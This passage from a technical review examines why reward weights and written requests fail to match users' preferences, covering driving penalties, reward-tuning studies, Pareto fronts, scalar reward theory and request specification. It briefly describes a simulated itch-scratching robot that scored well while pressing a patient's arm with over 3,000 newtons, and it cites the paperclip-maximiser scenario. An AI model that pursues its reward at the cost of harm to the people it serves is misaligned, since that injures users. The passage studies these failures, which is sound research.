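A designer who picks a penalty of −5 because it looks large next to +10 would probably be surprised by this result. The crash penalty would have to be about 100,000 points to require 100,000 km per collision on the same route.

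Knox and colleagues compared the indifference points with estimates for human drivers in the United States, based on collisions reported to the police. The least safe drivers in the comparison were drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still be acceptable. The estimates are rough, and a simulated collision may be less serious than one reported to the police, but that would hardly explain a factor of 2,000.

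The other reward function that passed the first test was for crossing an intersection. It gave 1 point for a successful crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. Suppose a safe crossing takes 5 seconds and a car that doesn't move waits out the 20-second limit. The totals are then 0.75 for success, −1 for waiting and about −10.1 for a crash halfway. The indifference point is a 0.84 probability of success, so crossing scores better on average than waiting even if nearly one attempt in six ends in a crash.

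Light collision penalties have a practical purpose. A car that has just begun to learn crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may learn to stay still and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty needed to keep a car moving depends on how well it currently drives, whereas the harm of a collision does not. A designer who keeps the penalty small is therefore using a weight suited to a car that is still learning. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value during training.

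Designers also reward behaviour they expect to help the car learn, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers. Examples include rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes may help a beginner drive steadily, but it discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Potential shaping, described earlier, avoids this because it is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee.

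Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every objective in money, so that the designer can add them without inventing weights. Governments already price some outcomes. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued small reductions in the risk of death at $11.6 million per statistical life. That figure would be a better basis for a collision penalty than a guess. The method would help less with the delivery robot's private rooms, which have no official price, and an average price could still be wrong for a particular user.

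### Weights that suit one learning algorithm

Booth and colleagues tested how trial and error affects a reward function when the designer knows exactly what the system should achieve. Their small simulated world, Hungry Thirsty, is a grid with food and water in different corners. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and must then return to the water. The true objective is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry.

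The designer assigns one number to each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. The ranking depended heavily on the settings of the learning algorithm. When they changed the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When they changed the learning rate instead, it was 0.11.

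The choice of algorithm mattered as much. For 107 human-written reward functions, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Agents trained with one of these functions went without hunger for about 232,000 steps over training under one algorithm and 107 steps under another.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to design a reward function for this world within an hour. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, and tried about four reward functions each. Of the 22 who tried more than one and whose final choice worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that a reward function they had tried and rejected did much better than their final one when Booth and colleagues retrained agents with standard algorithms. One participant rejected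 a function that scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

The participants had some reason to overfit, because a $10 bonus depended on how well their own combination of rewards, algorithm and settings performed. Overfitting differs from preference misalignment, because an overfitted reward function may still rank the right policy first, even if another algorithm fails to learn that policy. But overfitting means that a weight may be high or low because of the algorithm, so tuned weights are not a reliable guide to how much of one objective a designer would trade for another.

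For 16 of the 30 participants (53%), the best policy under the submitted reward function was wrong in at least some layouts of food and water. These reward functions did not match the participants' preferences, so more computation or a better algorithm wouldn't have helped.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to how participants chose the numbers. They found that 83% judged how good each state was on its own, whereas a planner adds up rewards over time. For example, one participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither. The ranking seems sensible, but in the hardest layout, where the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under these rewards is to drink forever and never eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 points per step. Even if it reaches the food without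 becoming thirsty, it can expect only about ten meals at 1 point each before it has to walk back, losing 1 point per step. The whole trip averages less than 0.2 points per step.

### Comparing weights with a person's ranking

The two tests from the driving review compare only two or three outcomes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the idea to a longer list. A person ranks a set of trips, the designer works out how the reward function ranks them, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is

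(P − Q) / (P + Q)

P is the number of pairs of trips that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. The result ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example with rewards of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option is a car that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes otherwise, so its average reward is 4. The reward function ranks this risky car above the parked one, while a person would probably do the reverse. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient counts every pair equally, although the one pair in the wrong order determines whether a dangerous car is sent out.

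The score also depends on which trips the person ranks. The delivery robot's original weights rank routes A, B and C in the opposite order to the user, so the coefficient is −1. Raising the weight on rooms to 3 brings the coefficient to 1, but the robot still takes the wrong route in the second building. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trips that differ widely in behaviour. In the Hungry Thirsty domain, scores from 12 trips correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

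In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 trips and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and the ranking, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the two rankings as well. They reported less mental effort when they had the coefficient.

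The follow-up was closer to real design work. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land between two flags. All participants saw 15 pairs of landings, an expert's choice from each pair, and the total reward that their current weights gave each landing. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with their final weights reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts on average, against 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. The coefficient did little to shorten the work, as participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

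Both experiments assume that someone has already expressed the right preferences. The "expert" ranking came from the game's true objective in the first experiment and from one researcher's judgment of the landings in the second. A designer could use a user's ranking in the same way, but the user would first have to watch and compare the trips. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient can mislead designers if the stated preferences don't match what the person believes.

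The follow-up also removes the manual work by having a program find weights that agree with as many of the expert's choices as possible. For Lunar Lander, the learned weights led to success in 70% of attempts, about as good as the weights people had tuned with the coefficient. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, preferences for aggressive driving produced a weight of 2.7 on overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions, while preferences for timid driving produced no reward for overtaking and a collision penalty of 2.4.

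The learning method largely ignores choices that strongly contradict the current weights. This limits the damage from labelling mistakes, but Muslimani and colleagues note that such choices can also reflect something missing from the reward function. If the delivery robot's reward function didn't include private rooms, a user's consistent choice of slow routes that avoid them could look like a series of labelling mistakes.

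### Looking for places where the weights fail

A designer can also search for situations like the second building before the robot meets them. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, treat the designer's weights as evidence about the true weights instead of as the final answer. They assume that designers tend to submit weights that work well in the environments they have tested:

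P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β · R*(w))

Here w is the set of weights the designer submits and w* is the true set. R*(w) is the total reward, by the true weights, of the trips the robot makes in the tested environments when it plans with w. β represents how reliable the designer is. The program uses this formula to work out which weights could still plausibly be the true ones. It then proposes the environment that should narrow them down most. The designer revises the weights to work there, and the process repeats.

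Suppose that after the first building, avoiding a room could be worth 3, 4, 5 or 6 minutes of the delivery robot's time, all equally likely. A building where avoiding two rooms takes 2 extra minutes would not help narrow this down, because the robot should avoid them under all four weights. If avoiding them takes 9 extra minutes, the robot should do so only if each room is worth more than 4.5 minutes, so either answer from the designer would rule out two of the four weights.

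He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane, with six weighted objectives. With simulated designers, whose true weights were known, the method reduced regret in new environments faster than choosing test environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for the driving they preferred, over four rounds with each approach. He and Dragan counted violations of seven criteria, such as colliding, leaving the road or stopping. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations when the method chose the environments. It also found cases where the car met all seven criteria but the experts still judged the driving to be bad, such as narrowly missing another car.

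The method assumes that a single set of weights produces the right behaviour everywhere, that the test environments cover what the robot will meet later, and that the designer can recognise good behaviour. It recovers the designer's preferences, so if an engineer thinks a private room is worth 2 minutes, the robot would reliably apply that value to a user who thinks it is worth 4. The user would have to judge the proposed environments to find that mismatch.

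### Language models that do the tuning

Language models can now run the whole cycle of guessing, training and revising. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods for doing this on 21 simulated robot tasks. In most of the methods, a model reads a description of the task, writes eight reward functions as computer code and trains a policy with each. It then revises the most successful functions, for five rounds in all. In one round for a robot arm that had to press a button, the policy trained with the best of the eight functions succeeded in 89% of attempts, and the policy trained with the worst never succeeded.

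This is still trial and error. Most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly change the coefficients. The study used the distance measure of Gleave and colleagues to check whether revision brought the rewards closer to the reference rewards supplied with the tasks. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly in only one and rose in ten. This isn't a failure in itself, because quite different rewards can produce the same good behaviour, but it is another reason not to read the final weights as anyone's preferences.

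Some methods judge success by the score that comes with each task, and others by showing images of the robot to a model that can interpret them. The standard comes from the benchmark's designers or from a short task description, and neither covers everything a user would care about. A robot trained to scratch a simulated patient's itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg. Two of the researchers also rated how natural the robots' movements looked. On two tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, they gave the lowest possible rating in 70 of 73 cases, even though some of the robots had earned high rewards.

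Human reviewers catch such problems only when they can see them. The raters' judgements of task completion correlated well with the benchmark score for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78) but much less for patient-assistance tasks (0.36), where success depends partly on the force of contact. The study recommends giving the judging model measurements that the images don't show. With force readings, the model could reject a contact force of 3,000 newtons, but it would still need information from the patient about how firmly to scratch.

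## Preferences that no set of weights can express

The tuning methods above assume that some set of weights can represent the user's preferences. For some preferences no such set exists, and a planner that minimises a weighted sum will then make choices the user disagrees with, however carefully someone tunes it.

### A route that no weighting selects

Suppose the delivery robot has three routes in another building. The user cares about time and intrusion, and lower scores are better on both.

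| Route | Minutes | Intrusion | Larger of half the minutes and the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Q | 16 | 5 | 8 |
| R | 20 | 0 | 10 |

All three routes are Pareto-optimal. If a minute has a weight of 1 and a point of intrusion has a weight of w, the totals are 10 + 10w for P, 16 + 5w for Q and 20 for R. Q has a lower total than R only if w is below 0.8, and a lower total than P only if w is above 1.2. No number meets both conditions, so no weighted sum selects Q. Even at w = 1, where P and R tie at 20, Q totals 21.

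This user doesn't want either problem to become too severe. She counts two minutes as one point of intrusion and judges a route by whichever problem is worse. The last column gives her scores, and Q is the best route. A planner that uses a weighted sum takes P or R instead, and her regret is 2 points.

A graph of minutes against intrusion shows why no set of weights selects Q. For any set of weights, the points with the same weighted total form a straight line. As this line moves outwards from zero, the first route it touches has the lowest total. The straight line between P and R passes through 15 minutes at an intrusion of 5, and Q lies just beyond it, at 16 minutes for the same intrusion, so the moving line always reaches P or R first. Researchers describe Q as lying in a concave region of the Pareto front, the set of all Pareto-optimal plans.

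The user's rule is an example of weighted Tchebycheff scoring, which multiplies each objective by a weight and takes the largest result instead of the sum. With suitable weights, it can find every Pareto-optimal plan, whatever the shape of the front. In an example from *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) with three Pareto-optimal policies, a weighted sum finds two and a form of Tchebycheff scoring finds all three.

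Learning the weights from the user's choices wouldn't help. If she picks Q over P, the program infers that w is above 1.2, and if she picks Q over R, it infers that w is below 0.8. Because it assumes a weighted sum, it has to treat one of these choices as a mistake, even though she applied the same rule both times.

### Judging each trip or the average

The robot could also choose between P and R by tossing a coin. Its trips would then average 15 minutes and 5 points of intrusion, which is better than Q. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, note that such random mixtures of policies can fill gaps in the Pareto front.

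The coin toss suits the user if she applies her rule to the averages over a year of deliveries, because it scores 7.5 and beats Q's 8. Taking P on two trips in three and R on the rest would be better still, at about 6.7. A weighted sum can't single out this mixture, because at w = 1 every mixture of P and R totals 20, and at any other weight the planner takes the same route on every trip. But if she applies her rule to each trip separately, she should stay with Q, because every trip on P or R scores 10.

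The difference is clearest when two options have the same averages. Suppose higher scores are better, option X always gives (5, 5), and option Y gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chance. Both average (5, 5). A user who cares about the worse of the two scores on each occasion would prefer X, because that score is always 5 with X and 0 with Y. A user who cares about the worse of the two averages would be indifferent.

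If G is the list of total scores from one run, u is the user's utility function and E is the average over runs, the two quantities are

utility of the average results: u(E[G])

average utility of the results: E[u(G)]

Scalarised expected returns are the utility of the average outcome, while expected scalarised returns are the average utility of the outcomes. The two are equal when utility is a weighted sum, but with other utility functions they can favour different choices. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with utility x₁² + x₂². One lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chance, and the other gives (1, 3) nine times in ten and (10, 2) otherwise. The utility of the average is 18 for the first lottery and about 12 for the second, but the average utility is 19 for the first and 19.4 for the second. The same person would therefore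 choose the first lottery under scalarised expected returns and the second under expected scalarised returns.

The right order depends on the situation. A power station with a yearly limit on emissions can make up for a dirty day with a clean one, so its average emissions matter. If the regulator instead fines it for each day above a limit, each day's emissions matter. A patient who will have a treatment only once has no use for its average result over many attempts. A designer who picks the wrong order can create a preference mismatch even with exactly the right utility function. Hayes and colleagues say that most research on multi-objective learning has used the utility of the average.

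### What a single reward can express

A designer can assign any reward to any state and action instead of adding up the objectives. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no reward function can rank every policy as the user's rule does, even with this freedom.

They consider k separate reward functions R₁, …, R_k and a rule that ranks all policies by their expected totals J₁, …, J_k. If some single reward function produces the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum:

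R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + w_kR_k(s, a)

A single reward can therefore express only those multi-objective preferences that amount to a weighting. The theorem has three conditions. The reward must be Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. The states, actions, dynamics and discount factor must stay the same. And the reward must reproduce the ranking of all policies, not just the best policy.

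The proof writes a policy's expected total as a sum over states and actions of each reward times how often the policy collects it, with later visits discounted. Every expected total is therefore a linear function of the same visit counts. Policies with equal J₁, …, J_k must rank equally, so the single reward must also give them equal totals. A linear function that can change only when at least one of several other linear functions changes is a weighted sum of those functions, plus a constant.

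Strict priorities fail this test whenever at least two objectives genuinely differ, meaning that neither is constant and their rankings of policies are neither the same nor opposite. For example, a user may want the fewest collisions and consider time only to break ties. Of the original routes A, B and C, she prefers B, which ties with C on collisions and is five minutes faster. With a weight of 1 on minutes, any collision weight above about 17 also selects B. But matching her whole ranking is harder. Suppose one robot always takes C, and a second takes B except on one trip in a thousand, when it takes A. The second robot has 0.0003 more collisions per trip and is about 5 minutes faster, so she prefers the first. The weighted sum gives the same ranking only if the collision weight is above about 16,700. If the second robot takes A once in a million trips, the weight must be about a thousand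 times higher, and no finite weight is high enough for every such comparison.

Weights can't express worst-case preferences either, unless the same objective is always the worst. If half the number of minutes exceeded the intrusion on every possible trip, the user of routes P, Q and R would in effect care only about time, and a weight of zero on intrusion would express her preference. This exception doesn't apply in the example, because intrusion is the larger number on P and the smaller on R.

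Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. The problem is much easier if only the best policy matters. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward function that works for any policy that always takes the same action in a given state: +1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. A designer could use this reward to make the robot take Q, but would have to know already that Q was the answer, and the reward would be useless in the next building.

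Even this approach cannot express some preferences. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should always go in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If always going left and always going right are both optimal under a Markovian reward, so is any mixture of the two. They also discuss an agent that should always be able to return to its starting point. A designer can write a reward for any one building by listing the places with no way back, but no single reward function works in every building.

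### The dispute over scalar reward

A scalar reward is a single number rather than a list with one number per objective. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that maximising such a reward is enough to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Scalar reward is not enough*. Silver and colleagues distinguish their proposal from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that a reward can represent any goal. The dispute covers both, but preference misalignment has more to do with the older hypothesis.

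One premise is that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations can't reach plans like Q, and that no single number can represent strict priorities. But a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted combination. At the end of each trip, the robot could receive a reward equal to minus the larger of half the minutes and the intrusion, which is the rule of a user who judges each trip separately. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the state must now include the minutes and intrusion so far. Skalse and Abate also prove that a Markovian reward can't express an aversion to risky totals across all possible courses of events when the discount factor is at least 0.5, but adding memory to the state can remove this limitation too.

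*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that if preferences over gambles satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, some scalar reward represents them, though it may depend on everything that has happened so far. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, about how they carry over from one step to the next.

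Some of the preferences above break the standard axioms:

- **Continuity** requires that, for any three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The user who puts collisions first ranks B above C and C above A. Any chance of A, however small, makes a gamble between A and B worse than C, and with no chance of A the gamble is simply B, which is better than C. So no gamble is exactly as good as C.
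- **Independence** requires that mixing two options equally with a third doesn't reverse their order. The user who judges averages prefers Q to P, by 8 to 10. If the robot takes R on half of its trips, P on the other half gives her 7.5 and Q gives her 9, so she now prefers P.
- **Completeness** requires an opinion on every pair of options, even if the opinion is that they are equally good. A user may have no idea how to compare a colleague's privacy with a small risk of injury. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must rule out goals that can't be compared.

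Bowling and colleagues treat the axioms as conditions that rational goals must meet. That seems too strict for the user who judges averages, because she may just be thinking about a whole year. If the year counts as a single course of events, her preferences satisfy independence again and a scalar reward can represent them. But the robot would then receive that reward once a year, which would make learning very slow.

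Silver and colleagues also argue that multi-objective learning is a special case of the general problem of scalar reward, and that solutions to special cases don't usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar reward is the special case, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. This is right as a matter of notation, but a designer can convert a longer list into a single reward if the utility function is known and satisfies the axioms. The designer can't do this when the utility function is not yet known or may change, as is usual with a new user.

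A third argument is that an agent with a single scalar reward might develop several objectives internally, as evolution produced animals that feel hunger, thirst and pain. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this could happen but think it is more practical for designers to specify the objectives. They also point out that food is worth more to an animal when it is hungry, so fixed weights can't describe its goals. This is weak evidence against scalar reward, because a reward function can depend on how hungry the animal is.

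Finally, Vamplew and colleagues argue that scalar reward would be undesirable even if it were sufficient. *Reward is enough* suggests that an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent system consumes all available resources to make paperclips. Having several objectives isn't a safeguard in itself, because an agent could be just as dangerous if the list left something out. But the example shows that *Reward is enough* could be right about intelligence without helping users much, because a robot that became highly intelligent by maximising its reward could still take route P when its user wanted Q.

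### Planners that keep objectives separate

A planner can instead keep a separate total for each objective and produce several policies with different trade-offs. The user, or a program given the user's utility function, then picks one. The user no longer has to express a preference as weights before seeing the available policies.

Comparing policies helps most when an objective is hard to value in money. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining company that could send most of its workforce to explore a promising site but might then fail to deliver what it has already sold. The contracts specify a penalty for failing to deliver, but nobody knows what the damage to the company's reputation would cost. The planner could compute the best policy for each of several estimates of that cost, and the managers could compare the policies instead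 of arguing about the estimate.

Keeping the objectives separate can also reveal better plans. The practical guide by Hayes and colleagues compares two studies of a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study combined both aims in one reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions, and some of the resulting policies were better than the originals. But a planner that keeps separate totals can still miss some policies. If it searches by trying every possible weighting, it will find P and R for the delivery robot but not Q. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) makes this criticism of methods that train language models with fixed weights, and proposes changing the weights during training to reach more of the front.

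Non-linear utility functions (anything other than a weighted sum) make planning harder. Standard methods work backwards from the end of a task using the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. These methods fail when the user judges a trip by the larger of two totals, because the best way to finish depends on how much time and intrusion have already accumulated. The usual solution is to add the running totals to the state. With whole numbers from 0 to 20 minutes and 0 to 10 points of intrusion, each location becomes up to 231 states. Potential shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best policy when utility is a weighted sum, may change it when utility is non-linear.

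Non-linear scoring rules can also disrupt training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several with PPO, a standard training algorithm that keeps each policy update small. They consistently interfered with this safeguard and worsened performance. Such difficulties help explain why weighted sums remain by far the most popular choice for multi-objective decision processes, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). Researchers are nevertheless moving towards non-linear functions that can express fairness, balance or caution about risk. *AETDICE* (2026) describes this shift and extends it to systems that learn from a fixed set of past data, where most methods still use weighted sums.

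Mertens and colleagues add that a user may care about single steps, whole runs and long-run averages at once. Their example is a company with three workers and three tasks that involve toxic substances. A worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, with some random variation. A high dose in one day is harmful, and so is a moderate dose every day for a month or for years. In the utility functions, the danger thresholds are about 25 per day and 400 per month.

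They trained a separate system for each timescale. The one for single days usually kept workers on the tasks that matched their skill. This put the most skilled worker on the most toxic task, for a dose of about 17.5 a day, which is safe for a day but adds up to 525 in a month. The one for whole months rotated the workers and kept everyone's monthly dose close to 400, but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The one for long-run averages protected the two more skilled workers and left the least skilled one with much of the most toxic work.

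No standard method combines the three timescales, so Mertens and colleagues multiplied the three utilities together and searched for a good policy by trial and error. The resulting policy put the least skilled worker on the most toxic task even more often. They take this as a sign that the company needs more staff or better protection. The experiment was small, with three training runs per method. Each timescale also had its own algorithm, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms.

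The shape of the utility function probably also contributed. It gives each worker a score between 0 and 1 that falls steeply around the threshold and then levels off, so further exposure hardly lowers the score once a worker is far above the threshold. On the monthly scale, a schedule that leaves all three workers at exactly 400 scores 1.5. Without the random variation, a schedule that keeps the least skilled worker on the most toxic task all month while the other two share the safer tasks scores almost 2. An employer who wanted to protect everyone would need a different function, such as one that scores a schedule by its worst-off worker.

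## Requests written before the user has seen the options

People usually give a language-model agent a written request rather than weights or a utility function, and the agent turns the request's conditions into a specification. Even a sincere and careful request can rule out the plan the user would like best, because the user usually writes it before knowing which plans are available.

Zhang and colleagues describe a traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8. She might gladly eat at lower-rated places that cost less than half as much, but she can't say in advance how low a rating she would accept, because that depends on which restaurants are available.

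### Cut-offs and compensation

Suppose the town has three restaurants, and each tenth of a rating point is worth $5 a meal to her.

| Restaurant | Rating | Price of a meal |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3.9 | $70 |
| Y | 3.5 | $28 |
| Z | 3.6 | $65 |

Only X meets her condition. But Y costs $42 less, and the 0.4 points she would give up are worth $20 to her. An agent that follows the request exactly books X, and her regret is $22 a meal.

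Lowering the minimum rating doesn't solve the problem. A minimum of 3.5 admits Y, but it also admits Z. She prefers X to Z because Z is only $5 cheaper and its rating is 0.3 points lower, a difference worth $15 to her. Adding a maximum price wouldn't exclude Z either, because any maximum that keeps X also keeps the cheaper Z. No combination of a minimum rating and a maximum price admits X and Y but excludes Z.

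A cut-off rejects any option that falls short in even one respect, but people who judge a whole option usually let a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another. Decision analysts call this compensation. Zhang and colleagues, drawing on Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, note that decision analysts therefore ask people to compare specific alternatives rather than state their trade-offs in the abstract.

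A specification can still express this traveller's trade-off if it takes a slightly richer form:

condition A, or (a looser version of A, and condition B)

For example, it could require a rating of at least 3.8, or at least 3.3 if meals cost less than $30. This admits X and Y but excludes Z.

### Why requests leave the trade-off out

The traveller may not have formed a trade-off between her objectives when she writes her request. *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) argues that consumers often lack well-defined preferences because they can process only so much information. They construct preferences when they have to choose, using strategies that depend on the task. The paper contrasts this with an approach that assumes decision makers are rational and that their preferences don't depend on how the options are described or how the question is asked. If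 that approach is right, the traveller already knows what a rating point is worth to her but left it out of her request.

People also forget things that matter to them. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list every objective relevant to choosing a business school, a choice they had recently made. The students then ticked the relevant objectives on a prepared list of 28 and matched these with the ones they had listed. The 62 who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average, but had thought of only 6.0 of those themselves. On average, students had left out 4 of their 10 most important objectives, and 71% had left out at least one of their top five.

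The prepared list probably exaggerates the gap, since ticking "availability of electives" takes less conviction than thinking of it. Students had also thought of an average of 3.6 of their top five objectives on their own. But if a request omits even one important objective, the planner may sacrifice it, and few people write a request for a weekend trip as carefully as they choose a business school.

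### False beliefs about the planner

A user who knows exactly what she wants can still write a bad request if she is wrong about what the planner can or will do. Suppose the delivery robot's user believes the fastest route avoids private rooms. She asks only for speed, because privacy doesn't seem to be at stake, and the robot drives through three of them.

In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) describe a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest tea leaves, which are poor-quality leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. Asking the user whether tea is all she wants would not reliably prevent such mistakes, because people don't mention what they can't imagine being otherwise. For example, she would never think to specify that the tea should contain water. The robot can instead ask about one particular fact at a time.

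The robot decides what to ask by using a plan the user suggests. She tells it to fetch a ladder, climb up to the good tea leaves and make the tea, not knowing that it can't climb. The robot simulates this plan in a model of her beliefs and finds the final state she expects, which includes good tea but also a ladder that the robot has used. Her real goal must be some part of that state. If the robot can achieve all of it in another way, it can start without asking. Otherwise it asks about individual facts, starting with those whose answers are likely to be most useful. In the tea example it asked 4.2 questions on average, out of a possible 8. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried the method on 25 standard planning problems. It needed no questions in 13 of them, but in five problems about stacking blocks it asked nearly every question available.

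*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends this idea to reward functions. The paper defines an expectation as a limit on how often the planner visits certain states. For example, a user may expect it never to enter a private room. A reward function is misspecified if it would meet the user's expectations in the world as she imagines it, but at least one policy that is optimal in the real world violates one of them.

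Their first theorem is that sometimes no reward function works in both worlds. In their example, the supervisor has confused a switch that leads to a safe end state with one that leads to an unsafe end state. Every reward function that seems right to her makes the robot press the wrong switch. This example works only if the rewards are for pressing the switches, since a reward for being in the safe state would produce the right result in both worlds. The theorem doesn't show how common such cases are. But it does mean that looking for the user's one true reward function can fail even though her expectation that the robot should end up safe still makes sense in the real world.

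Their method therefore works backwards from the reward function to the expectations. Using a model of the user's beliefs, it makes two lists:

- states that no optimal policy visits, which she may want the robot to avoid
- states that every optimal policy visits, which she may want it to reach

For the delivery robot, the first list would contain the private rooms and everywhere else off the route she imagines. The method then looks for a policy that satisfies both lists in the real building. If there isn't one, it finds the policy that comes closest and asks her about the states where that policy departs from the lists. It repeats this until it finds a suitable policy or establishes that none exists.

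Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method in five kinds of simulated grid world with up to 144 squares. It asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the grid, and took less than four minutes. An older method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within half an hour. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which tries to infer the true reward function from the stated one, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. But it could not ask questions, so the answers, rather than the theory behind the method, may account for much of the difference.

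The new method guarantees a policy that violates no expectations, but only if the robot knows what the user believes and the user answers every question correctly. In the tests, a program answered the questions. The method also treats each state as required, forbidden or unimportant, so the delivery robot's user could tell it to avoid private rooms, but not that she would let it enter one to save ten minutes.

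### The effect of one missing trade-off

Zhang and colleagues study trade-offs of this kind in a test called ReSHAPE. An agent receives a request, consults a simulated user and returns a revised specification. A separate planner, which can't contact the user, then looks for a plan that meets the revised specification. Researchers can therefore judge the specification separately from the planning.

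The study uses 88 travel cases and 87 shopping cases built from existing benchmarks. In each case, the simulated user has six preferences, such as cheap meals or highly rated lodging, each of low, medium or high importance. A formula scores a plan by how far it exceeds or falls short of the user's expectations, then subtracts a penalty for overspending. The penalty is almost zero at 10% over budget but very large at double the budget. The simulated user judges plans by the standard of acceptability described earlier, including one deal-breaker. A language model puts these verdicts into words without revealing any scores or thresholds.

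To check this simulated user, 20 students each judged six travel cases on behalf of a described traveller, choosing between a plan that met the request and one that didn't. They chose the plan that didn't meet the request 70% of the time when it offered compensation the traveller cared about, but only 18% of the time when it offered something unimportant to the traveller. Overall, the students' choices agreed with the simulated user's 76% of the time. No fixed set of answers could have agreed with them more often, because the students also disagreed with one another. This is good evidence that the formula turns a described set of preferences into reasonable choices. It doesn't show that travellers leave such trade-offs out of their own requests, because the students didn't write requests or choose for themselves.

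Adding the one correct trade-off to the travel requests raised the share of cases in which the planner found an acceptable plan from 12% to 55%. A second planner improved from 14% to 47%. In shopping, the first planner improved from 26% to 38% and the second from 22% to 57%. Ignoring the user's conditions altogether was worse than following them. The planner nearly always delivered a travel plan, but only 8% were acceptable. In a typical travel case, only about 6 in 10,000 possible plans were acceptable, so a planner with no conditions to guide it was unlikely to find one.

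These figures show how much a missing trade-off can worsen a plan, but not how often real requests omit one. Zhang and colleagues kept only cases in which the trade-off led to a clearly better plan and improved the specification more than simple changes such as raising the budget. Their program also created simulated users who care little about something the request restricts and a lot about something that can compensate for it. This setup may seem contrived, although the business school study found that people do leave out objectives that matter to them.

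The planner also contributes to the low success rate. The original request always allows at least one acceptable plan, but the planner has no access to the user's preferences, and the user receives the first plan it submits that meets the conditions. A planner with access to those preferences would do better with the same request, though it still couldn't choose a plan that the request rules out.

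### Asking questions and showing plans

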